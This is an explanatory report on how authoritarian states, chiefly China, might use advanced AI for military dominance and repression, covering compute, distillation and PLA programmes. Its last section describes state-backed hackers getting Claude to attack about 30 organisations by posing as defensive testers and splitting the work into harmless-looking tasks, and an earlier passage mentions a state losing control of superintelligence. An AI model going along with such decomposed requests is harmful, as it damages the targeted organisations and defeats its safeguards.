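# Authoritarian states and advanced AI: the risk of lasting military superiority and deep repression

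## What is the danger, and who has set it out?

Researchers and AI developers have warned for some years that authoritarian states could use advanced artificial intelligence to dominate other countries, control their own people, or both. An authoritarian state, or autocracy, is one whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections and whose rulers face few independent checks. These writers describe such a government gaining power that nobody can later take away, through AI that is either more capable than its rivals' or merely good enough for its own purposes. Most of the discussion is about China, where the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) rules without competitive elections and the AI industry is second only to that of the United States.

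### Dominance and repression

To dominate other states with AI, a state needs a lead over them. A fleet of AI-controlled drones wins a war only if the other side has nothing to match it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superhuman AI, therefore treats any military advantage from AI as relative. It is unclear how big the lead must be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that very advanced AI might overwhelm a country equipped with today's systems and still fail against one whose AI is only slightly behind.

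A government does not need better AI than other countries to repress its own citizens. Those citizens have no comparable AI, and a foreign power's better model does little to help them. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* to illustrate how several powers might each have advanced AI, with none able to overpower the others, while each could still repress its own population. A stable balance between states, the usual remedy for fear of conquest, would therefore leave domestic repression unchanged. So would a policy of keeping democracies ahead, because a government whose AI is a year or two behind can still use it against its own citizens.

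The two dangers can also combine. A regime that had no fear of revolt and that no foreign army could stop would face neither of the checks that have ended such regimes in the past. Amodei calls the result a global totalitarian dictatorship.

All of this assumes that someone has solved the problem of control, so that the AI does what the government tells it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that assumption may be false. A state that raced to build AI far beyond human ability might lose control of it, leaving the AI in power instead of the state. That is a separate danger with its own literature.

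### Frontier models, compute and powerful AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable at a given time. As the technology advances, a model can lose the label within months.

Compute is the processing power, supplied by advanced chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Amodei and the other founders of Anthropic were among the first to document the "scaling laws", the observation that models improve predictably at nearly every measurable cognitive skill as developers add compute and training tasks. Compute also determines how many copies of a trained model can work at the same time. Some non-democratic countries host large datacenters but have no company that produces frontier models, so they could run somebody else's model on a large scale but could not build a better one.

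The stronger versions of the threat concern powerful AI, meaning AI that is at least as capable as top human experts in nearly all cognitive work and runs in many copies. Many authors call much the same thing artificial general intelligence (AGI). Rendall and colleagues use AGI for systems that match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks, and reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond that.

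Amodei's more detailed definition describes a model that would outdo Nobel laureates in most fields. It would work through a computer as a remote employee does, and could work alone for days or weeks on a task. It could also control robots or laboratory equipment, though it would have no body. The chips that trained it could run millions of copies, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, on separate jobs or together on one. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in January 2026 he thought it could be as little as one or two years away, or considerably further.

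The military argument depends heavily on the number of copies. In a follow-up essay later in 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines 100 million of these geniuses and assigns 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence, with more than half to spare. A country without such AI, or even three years behind, might then resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Amodei gives no calculation for the three years, which is an illustration.

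Repression can make do with much less. Facial recognition cameras and automatic censorship filters are already in service, and neither needs a frontier model.

### How the idea developed

The concern predates today's AI. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed a repressive world regime among the ways humanity could permanently lose most of its potential. He wrote that a small group could establish such a regime if it controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals. In a separate entry, he suggested that advanced surveillance might make a world government secure against revolt. The later argument about authoritarian states uses both ideas, though Bostrom did not apply them to any particular state.

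*The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan in a volume that Bostrom co-edited, draws on the history of dictatorship to examine the survival of totalitarian states. In a 2005 preview on the site Econlib, Caplan asked whether the Nazi and Stalinist systems were short-lived by nature or by luck, and identified succession between rulers as the weak point that technology might fix.

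Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the term that most later writers use, "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other assets large enough to allow complete world domination. In an online reading group on the book, hosted by KatjaGrace (2014) in *Superintelligence 7*, one participant cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas, in which a few hundred men with better technology brought down empires of millions. Others replied that the Spanish owed much of their success to disease and large numbers of local allies. The same participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it alone had nuclear weapons. The reply was that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Neither dispute was settled, but they show how hard it is to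 tell, even with hindsight, whether a technical lead was enough by itself.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage more strictly than Bostrom does, as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Bostrom's definition requires only that a state could take over the world, so a lead might meet his definition but not the newer one.

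By 2025 enough people held some version of this view that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) named it the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect AI eventually to do most of the research that produces better AI, so that even a small lead starts to widen by itself. They expect the leader then to use the same research capacity to develop weapons, until it can disable every rival's defences with little loss to itself. The paper draws the doctrine largely from Amodei, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner and *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, which also warns that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. It contrasts this doctrine with a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over much human work without ever giving one country the means to defeat all the others.

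Amodei first wrote about the subject at length in *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024. The essay was mostly about what AI could do for health, poverty and science, and he was less hopeful about politics. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes a passage in which he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy and peace in the way he expected it to favour health, since conflict has two sides and AI can help either. He wanted democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrived.

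### The fullest statement: *The Adolescence of Technology*

In the January 2026 essay, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes as a 38-page sequel, Amodei turns from the benefits of AI to its risks. He asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when, around 2027, a country of 50 million people appears, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to think ten times as fast as we do. He says the adviser should worry, among other things, that a dictator built and owns the country.

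He thinks AI changes the nature of repression because it can replace the people autocrats need to carry out their orders. People sometimes refuse to be as cruel as an autocrat wants, and an automated police force or army would remove that limit. He then names four tools.

The first tool is fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones, run by powerful AI on board and coordinated worldwide by a stronger AI, that could beat any army and follow every citizen. The second is AI surveillance, which would break into most of the world's computer systems and read and interpret the communications on them. A government could then list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who have never said so. The third is AI propaganda, in which a personal AI companion would study someone for years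 and slowly shape their opinions. The last is strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck", which would plan diplomacy, war and economic policy and make the other three tools more effective.

The evidence for these four uses of AI is uneven. It is strongest for surveillance, because the CCP already uses AI for this, including against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. Drones have changed the war in Ukraine, but Amodei notes that most of those in use are not fully autonomous. For propaganda, he extrapolates from people who form romantic attachments to chatbots or lose touch with reality while using them, a much smaller effect than brainwashing most of a population. The virtual Bismarck is based on the definition of powerful AI, not on anything observed. Amodei says he does not mean to convey certainty "or even likelihood".

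Amodei also ranks the actors who worry him by their access to AI, existing political power and record of repression. The CCP comes first because it combines strong AI, autocratic government and a working surveillance state, and he considers the Chinese people the most likely victims. Democracies that are competitive in AI come second. He thinks they need some of these tools for defence, but the tools take so few people to operate that a government could evade the safeguards that normally stop its army and spies from acting against the public. Non-democratic countries with large datacenters come third, since they could seize the machines and run the models on them. AI companies come last. They have the chips, the expertise and daily contact with huge numbers of users, but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

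The order is slightly surprising. Democracies rank above every autocracy except China, so capability counts for at least as much as the form of government.

He also answers some objections. He is unwilling to rely on nuclear weapons because they might not deter a state with powerful AI. Defences such as counter-drones and better cybersecurity would work only for a country whose AI is about as good as the attacker's, so they still depend on who leads in AI, and he fears that a lead could reinforce itself.

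Amodei has a commercial stake in the argument. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, and the essay recommends keeping advanced chips from China and arming democracies with AI. Both policies would suit the company. He admits that it is somewhat awkward to put AI companies on the list, and he asks for closer scrutiny of them, which could hurt Anthropic. A critic in the magazine Current Affairs objected that Amodei describes a terrible power while working to refine it and hand it to the American military, and that he divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. None of this makes the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to look for evidence that does not come from people who sell AI.

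*Democracy Dies in Data Centers* reaches similar conclusions about repression through a different argument, which includes two routes that are not among Amodei's four tools. AI could replace human company, leaving people less able to organise, and it could replace their labour, leaving them poorer and with less bargaining power.

### The case against

*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026), written for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and published in June 2026, rejects the idea that AI inherently favours autocracies. It takes China as the best test, since no state has tried harder to use AI for political control. Carrozza and colleagues grant that Chinese surveillance has made anonymous organising much more difficult, above all in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region. Yet recorded protests have kept rising,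 over unpaid wages, seized land, pollution and, in 2022, the COVID lockdowns. Cameras make protest riskier but don't resolve the grievances behind it, and people who know that the state is watching and censoring them may come to trust it less. Carrozza and colleagues see a greater risk in semi-democratic countries, whose governments can now buy ready-made systems of control of a kind that took China decades to build. Their evidence is about tools in use today, which still depend on neighbourhood committees and local police. Amodei is forecasting machines that would replace those people, so he and the PRIO paper could both be right about different periods.

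### The links in the argument

The argument for this threat depends on several claims, each of which could be wrong independently. A government has to turn AI into military power and stay ahead of other states to dominate them, but it can repress its own people without doing either.

- Gaining capability: the state builds, buys or steals AI good enough for its purpose.
- Turning it into force: that AI yields weapons and operations that can defeat a major military power.
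- Keeping the lead: rivals fail to catch up before the advantage has done its work.
- Controlling a population: AI lets the regime find and stop opposition that it would otherwise miss.
- Making that control last: the regime survives the deaths of its leaders, splits among them, economic failure and pressure from abroad.

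## Could an authoritarian state take the lead in AI?

China is the only authoritarian state with companies anywhere near the frontier. At the end of 2026, their best released models are about six to nine months behind the best American ones. Whether China could catch up or take the lead depends mostly on chips and on how much its companies can keep learning from American models.

### How far behind is China?

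Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single index. Every model to top the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), matches new Chinese models with American ones of similar ability, using a method from school exams. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on θ − δ. The chance is 50% when the two are equal and rises as θ − δ increases. CAISI estimates both values from the test results. In May, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched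 the Beijing company's model with an American one released six months before it.

Press coverage has swung much more than these measurements. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, had beaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models at one kind of coding. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) showed it well behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the American models. When it tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so about 20 times. By mid-September K3 had slipped from third to ninth in the ranking kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis,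 according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

The same company's scores suggest that the gap grew in the autumn. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August Z.ai's newest model had 60 points and Claude Opus 5 had 63. By November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Some of that change occurred because Artificial Analysis had added tests on which Chinese models do worse. The Tom's Hardware article also cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the gap could now reach nine months.

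Other evidence suggests that the gap is narrowing. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports the British institute's finding that leading downloadable models, most of them Chinese, trailed by four to seven months at hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported an analyst's estimate that the gap was down to 3%, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single set of tests. Such a figure can hide much larger gaps on particular tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one of CAISI's maths tests, close to the 100% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but on a programming test that CAISI had kept private it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%.

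### What released models leave out

All these figures compare publicly available models, so they probably understate the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the gap for this reason, though this is the author's personal estimate.

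Chinese developers also have strong reasons to do well on well-known tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* notes that the scores directly affect their share prices, and that many AI companies, including American ones, buy training data to improve on tests where they are behind. *How far behind are open models?* found that downloadable models were eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones.

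The gap could be smaller than it looks, because Chinese companies have started to withhold more of their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. They have usually published these, so anyone could download and test the models. But Alibaba offers its larger Qwen 4 model only through its own service, and Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability. If this continues, outsiders will know less about the best Chinese models, as is already the case with the best American ones. A secret state project would be even harder to detect, although one big enough to matter would need a great many chips.

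### Chips, and the machines and memory behind them

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May that imagines two futures for US-China competition in AI, treats compute as China's great weakness. It estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its restrictions. Anthropic thinks the United States might have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 with tighter controls on chips and on copying. Anthropic has a commercial stake, so its numbers need checking.

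Epoch AI, which sells neither chips nor models, made its own estimate based on how many chips Huawei could build with the memory available to it. It expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 chips and Nvidia's to 23 million. That puts Huawei at just under 4% of Nvidia's output, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, which supports Anthropic's figure for 2026. For later years, Epoch AI is at least as pessimistic about Huawei, whose share could stay around 1% through 2028 if it had only Chinese-made memory.

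The 4% figure makes China look weaker than it is, because it leaves out the foreign chips that China already has. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of all AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The US lead by this measure is about seven to one, which is large but much smaller than the twenty-five to one implied by the 4% figure.

Huawei can't easily make more or better chips, partly because export controls (legal limits on selling listed goods to certain countries) keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. These machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and Epoch AI doubts that China will produce its own before 2030. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, has to use older machines. It can print finer patterns with them by going over the same layer several times, but this is slower and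 costs more. SMIC's transistors are about half as dense as those in Nvidia's newest chips.

Memory is the tighter limit for now. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026. Huawei has relied partly on a stockpile of foreign memory, which Epoch AI expects it to use up this year. About half of its 2026 chips use a slower type instead. Chinese factories are expanding, so Nvidia's lead should shrink to 11 times as much memory by 2028. But by then, Nvidia's chips should do about nine times as much computing for each gigabyte.

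### Talent, energy, money and data

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that several advantages people often attribute to China can make up for its shortage of chips.

China trains many of the world's best AI researchers, but a lot of them work in America. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have less compute for trying out ideas. Researchers of Chinese origin make up more than a third of the top AI researchers in the United States. That could become a weakness for the United States if its government made them unwelcome, though Qian doubts that it would change much in the short run.

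China has a more solid advantage in electricity, generating about twice as much as the United States. Cheap power makes it more practical to use inefficient chips. According to Tom's Hardware, one Huawei system of 384 processors draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system. But almost two thirds of China's electricity goes to industry, and companies still need chips to make use of any spare power.

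Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives annualised AI revenue of $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Six leading Chinese companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, bring in about $11 billion combined. The Chinese state could cover some of the difference and has already put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips.

Surveillance seems to give a state little advantage in data for training frontier models, though many people assume otherwise. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so Chinese and American developers start from much the same, largely Western, internet. Recent progress has come increasingly from later stages of training on specialised tasks such as programming, for which street camera footage is of little use. Qian says these stages took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and are projected to take 55% by late 2026.

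### How a follower keeps up

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 or 14 months behind American ones if they could not follow American work so closely. It compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding in the leader's slipstream. The estimate draws on work by the think tank IFP, which found that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks distillation cuts that lead in half.

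In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model huge numbers of prompts and trains its own model on the answers, so that its model copies some of the stronger one's abilities. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, cited Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million such exchanges. ChinaTalk describes a later campaign by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges. Some of the Chinese research on avoiding detection comes from people linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

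By spring 2026, the leading American AI companies and the White House were objecting to distillation by Chinese developers. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a Chinese reply from that May, calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique. It is, but the American companies complain that the Chinese developers broke their terms of service to build competing products. In September, the FBI and two other American agencies publicly accused Chinese developers of malicious distillation.

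American companies now hide most of their models' written reasoning, which is the most valuable part to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have reduced data harvesting by 90 to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Programming ability is especially hard to protect, because customers have to see the code and commands a model produces, and anyone copying the model can run the code to check whether it works.

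Distillation needs a better model to copy, so it can bring a follower close to the leader but is unlikely to put it ahead. More chips could do so, and some reach China despite the export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute, though the true number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Trade records also suggest smuggling. Chinese figures show servers worth $3.8 billion arriving from Malaysia from April 2024 to June 2025, but Malaysian figures show only $0.6 billion worth leaving for China.

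Chinese companies have also rented chips they can't buy. Anthropic's *2028* cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian datacenters. The controls didn't prevent this because they covered the sale of chips, not their remote use. Washington has since tightened the rules on renting. Tom's Hardware relays a Reuters report that Z.ai delayed its releases as a result.

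The last route is to steal the weights of a finished model. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, so they would fit on a single hard drive. A spy who copied an American company's weights would get the whole model, possibly one the company had not released. A follower could catch up overnight this way, and the public might never find out. IFP's estimate covers only distillation, so any gain from theft would be additional. The thief would still need chips to run the model, and would not necessarily know how to build the next one.

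### If ideas matter more than chips

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of building and training models, has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. This complicates the case for the importance of compute. It is also in tension with *2028*, in which Anthropic had written that most gains have historically come from using more compute, though the two claims could both be true of different periods.

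A training run of that size may be within China's reach. An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 100,000 of them could do 10^26 in about a month. Epoch AI's median figures imply that China had around two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. These have many owners and are already used for other work, but a determined government could presumably bring 100,000 of them together.

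Compute still matters for finding the better methods, because developers discover them by running many experiments. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. ChinaTalk, following the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho, sees little reason to expect companies with less compute to make such discoveries faster. So a lead in chips probably does produce a lead in models, but indirectly, through methods that are much harder to guard than chips. These methods spread through papers, gossip and staff who change jobs. Kaplan's statement is also a reason to be wary of IFP's 13-month figure, which comes from converting compute directly into time.

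Even if a country can train a model cheaply, its supply of chips limits how many copies it can run. Stewart reports an estimate that all the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million frontier-model agents at once. A country with a tenth of those chips could run 3 to 17 million. It would be badly outnumbered in a contest with the United States, but it would have a very large workforce for monitoring its own citizens.

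### What is Beijing aiming at?

The CCP wants China to lead in AI, but it is less clear that the party is racing to build powerful AI. Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are trying to build frontier models, but the government's AI+ plan is mainly about spreading the use of AI across the economy and the state. The government gives similar weight to "embodied intelligence", or AI in robots and other machines. Anthropic sees a danger in this focus on adoption too. In the worse of its two scenarios, China has slightly weaker models but gains the advantage by using them more quickly and widely.

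Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the reverse is true of China. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* he restates his finding that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it is worse at spreading a new technology through its economy than at developing one. China has giant cloud computing companies, for example, but its businesses use the cloud at half the American rate. Ding has studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they took decades to spread. Electricity changed armies slowly, and mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He therefore rejects Anthropic's claim that a regime could deploy a new AI capability within weeks.

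Cloud use is only a proxy, and AI may spread faster than electricity did if it can help install itself. Ding accepts that AI could be different, but he points to a team of three engineers at OpenAI who had AI write all their code and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up that code. His finding probably matters more for China's economy and armed forces than for repression, because an average over all Chinese businesses reveals little about the police, who have had money and orders to adopt surveillance technology for years. Qian's warning about mistaking ambitions for achievements also applies to AI+, because a plan for wide adoption doesn't show that adoption has happened.

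### Russia, Iran, North Korea and the Gulf

No other autocracy is close to China. If the United States and China have 82% of the world's AI compute, all other countries share the remaining 18%, and much of that belongs to democracies.

Russia has good mathematicians, and its companies Sberbank and Yandex train their own language models. But it cannot make advanced chips, sanctions have cut off the legal supply, and many of its programmers left after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Iran has been under sanctions for much longer and was at war in 2026. North Korea is poorer than either. Its hackers have stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so theft may be its best chance of getting a frontier model, but it would have very few chips to run one.

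Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are in nearly the opposite position. They have money, energy and large datacenters, but no company at the frontier. They also need the US government's permission to buy the American chips for those datacenters. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

None of these governments has to build a frontier model to use a fairly good one, because Chinese companies give their models away. Running Kimi K3 takes about 64 AI chips, which is trivial for a Gulf state and probably manageable for Russia or Iran.

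## What military AI do authoritarian states already have?

Russia and Iran have used cheap drones in war on a very large scale, but most of those drones have a human pilot or follow a fixed route. China has a much broader military AI programme but has not tested it in war. Most of the public evidence about it comes from exercises, parades and requests to suppliers, and a request for a drone swarm does not show that China has a working one.

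### China's plan for "intelligentized" war

Chinese doctrine divides the modernisation of the PLA into three overlapping phases. Mechanization gives it modern ships, aircraft and vehicles. Informatization connects them through networks, so that one unit can fire at what another has seen. Intelligentization adds AI to sort the data, recommend decisions and control uncrewed weapons. China has made a lot of progress on the first two phases and is now moving into the third, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, which summarises work by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A US Army command, T2COM (2025), gives 2035 as the PLA's target date for a fully intelligentized force.

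The US Defense Department thinks the PLA's main theory of war is probably "system destruction warfare", which means paralysing an enemy by striking the communications, sensors and command posts that hold its forces together. This requires finding the weak points in a complicated, changing system before the enemy can fix them, and the PLA wants AI to help. In an article quoted by The Washington Times (2026), the PLA's newspaper predicts that air combat will "inevitably" become intelligentized, with uncrewed aircraft coordinating themselves under AI management.

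Some Chinese military thinkers are more cautious. The Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) cites the PLA scholar Wang Ronghui, who accepts that AI makes fighting more efficient but thinks winning still takes human initiative and creativity.

The Pentagon's latest annual report on Chinese military power, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (December 2025), describes a PLA that relies increasingly on AI as it prepares for a possible attack on Taiwan, according to FDD's *China's Rapid Military Build-Up Highlighted in New Report* (2025). The department also thinks China has been catching up in generative AI, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025). But a passage quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on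 China's Military* describes intelligentized warfare as a revolution that China expects but has not yet completed.

### What the PLA has asked for

The most detailed public evidence comes from the PLA's requests for proposals, in which it describes something it wants and invites companies to bid. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and an OpenAI language model to pick these out of a larger set and translate them, then read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals. They concentrated on command, sensing, communications, hacking and targeting, and left most requests for robots, vehicles and chips to later papers.

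*China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article that accompanies the CSET study, describes Chinese work on drone swarms that can identify and track targets and coordinate attacks on them. One request in the CSET study is for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others concern the radio networks within a swarm, which have to keep working while drones drop out and the enemy jams the signals.

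The PLA also wants decision support systems, software that gathers information and suggests what a commander should do. Some would help choose targets. Others would use news, social media and business data to forecast political tensions or unrest in other countries. Similar American systems tend to focus on planning and managing forces. The PLA wants these systems partly because its leaders don't trust the judgement of their own officers, few of whom have any combat experience. Probasco and colleagues worry that the PLA might therefore rely on the software too much and misread an American signal in a crisis.

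Many requests concern submarines, where the United States has a large advantage. Some are for AI that recognises a submarine from its sound on sonar. Others are for background data on ocean noise, saltiness and temperature, which help to predict how sound travels. A navy that knows what an empty patch of sea normally sounds like is more likely to notice when something is there. One proposed system would add satellite measurements of the height and temperature of the sea surface.

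The PLA has asked for algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit and orientation and detect when it changes course. These could help the PLA attack satellites or avoid collisions. The Chinese phrase for "target detection" is also the ordinary term for finding objects in an image. Some of the algorithms may use only orbital mechanics and no AI. The Decoder also mentions work on small robots to latch onto and disable enemy satellites.

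The requests involving deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) are harder to dismiss. One is for a system that would collect material in at least ten languages, build a searchable library from it, and put faces from the library onto people in other videos. Another is for software to detect such fakes. Some of the equipment is for use in Tibet, so the PLA may also have domestic audiences in mind.

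These notices show what the PLA wants, but not whether a company built the system, whether it worked, or whether any unit adopted it. Many have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they are for experiments that the PLA expects will often fail. None is for a major weapons system, and classified projects are excluded, so the most important programmes may be missing. Probasco and colleagues did not count the requests by type, because many were too vague or covered several tasks. The documents are no longer online, and the study does not cite them individually, so other researchers can't easily check the findings.

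*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) draws on 2,857 PLA contract award notices from the same two years and finds that the PLA's AI suppliers had become more diverse. A contract is better evidence of actual equipment than a request, though it still doesn't prove that the product works.

A long list of requests can also be a sign of weakness, since armies ask for what they lack. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study of the PLA's weaknesses for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls submarine and anti-submarine warfare the Chinese navy's "Achilles' heel", which fits the many requests for help with finding submarines.

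### What the PLA has tested and what it uses

The PLA used AI in exercises in 2026 to recognise targets, divide them among weapons and support commanders' decisions, according to the Syrian news agency SANA's summary of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). China also displayed Atlas, an AI-assisted drone swarm, and Jiutian, a large drone that can launch and coordinate many small ones. It is hard to tell from a display how either would cope with jamming or enemy fire.

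The PLA is also short of data. To train a system to recognise American radars or warships, developers need recordings and images of them in many conditions, and these are often secret. According to SANA, Chinese researchers regard the shortage of realistic data as an obstacle, and data on how Russian drones perform in Ukraine could help fill the gap. The PLA is trying to learn from Russia in other ways too. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update* (2026) reports joint training in July that included drone warfare and fighting in cities.

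The PLA already has large drones such as the Wing Loong-2, the CH-4 and the GJ-11. ISW's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) compares them to the American MQ-9 Reaper, which people fly by remote control. The PLA's drones are sophisticated aircraft for long reconnaissance and strike missions, unlike the cheap drones used in large numbers over Ukraine. T2COM expects that in an attack on Taiwan, long-range drones would find radars and artillery and pass their positions to smaller one-way drones launched from trucks.

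Jones and colleagues doubt that the PLA could do this well. They interviewed military personnel and officials from the United States, Taiwan, Japan and other countries, some of whom had met Chinese forces at sea or in the air, and concluded that the PLA could have serious trouble in wartime with targets it had not planned for. Each unit has a military commander and a political commissar, who may disagree, and corruption has led to defective weapons and falsified training and maintenance records. AI might speed up some decisions, but software that relies on false records will include broken equipment in its plans. Jones and colleagues deliberately looked for weaknesses because most of the literature is about Chinese strengths, and they agree that the PLA is improving in almost every area.

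Language models are the easiest kind of AI for the PLA to adopt, because Chinese companies release good ones for free. A US congressional report covered in *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) found that the PLA used models including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for cyberwarfare training, and had explored using Chinese models on isolated networks to write software and run AI agents. Some Chinese defence researchers have used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own systems, according to Baptista's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026). The PLA is also seeking Nvidia chips for AI-enabled weapons because Chinese processors are not as good, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

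### Hacking with AI

Hacking is the only area with good evidence that a Chinese state-backed group has used frontier AI against foreign targets. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. They had told Claude that they worked for a security company running defensive tests, and had split the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions.

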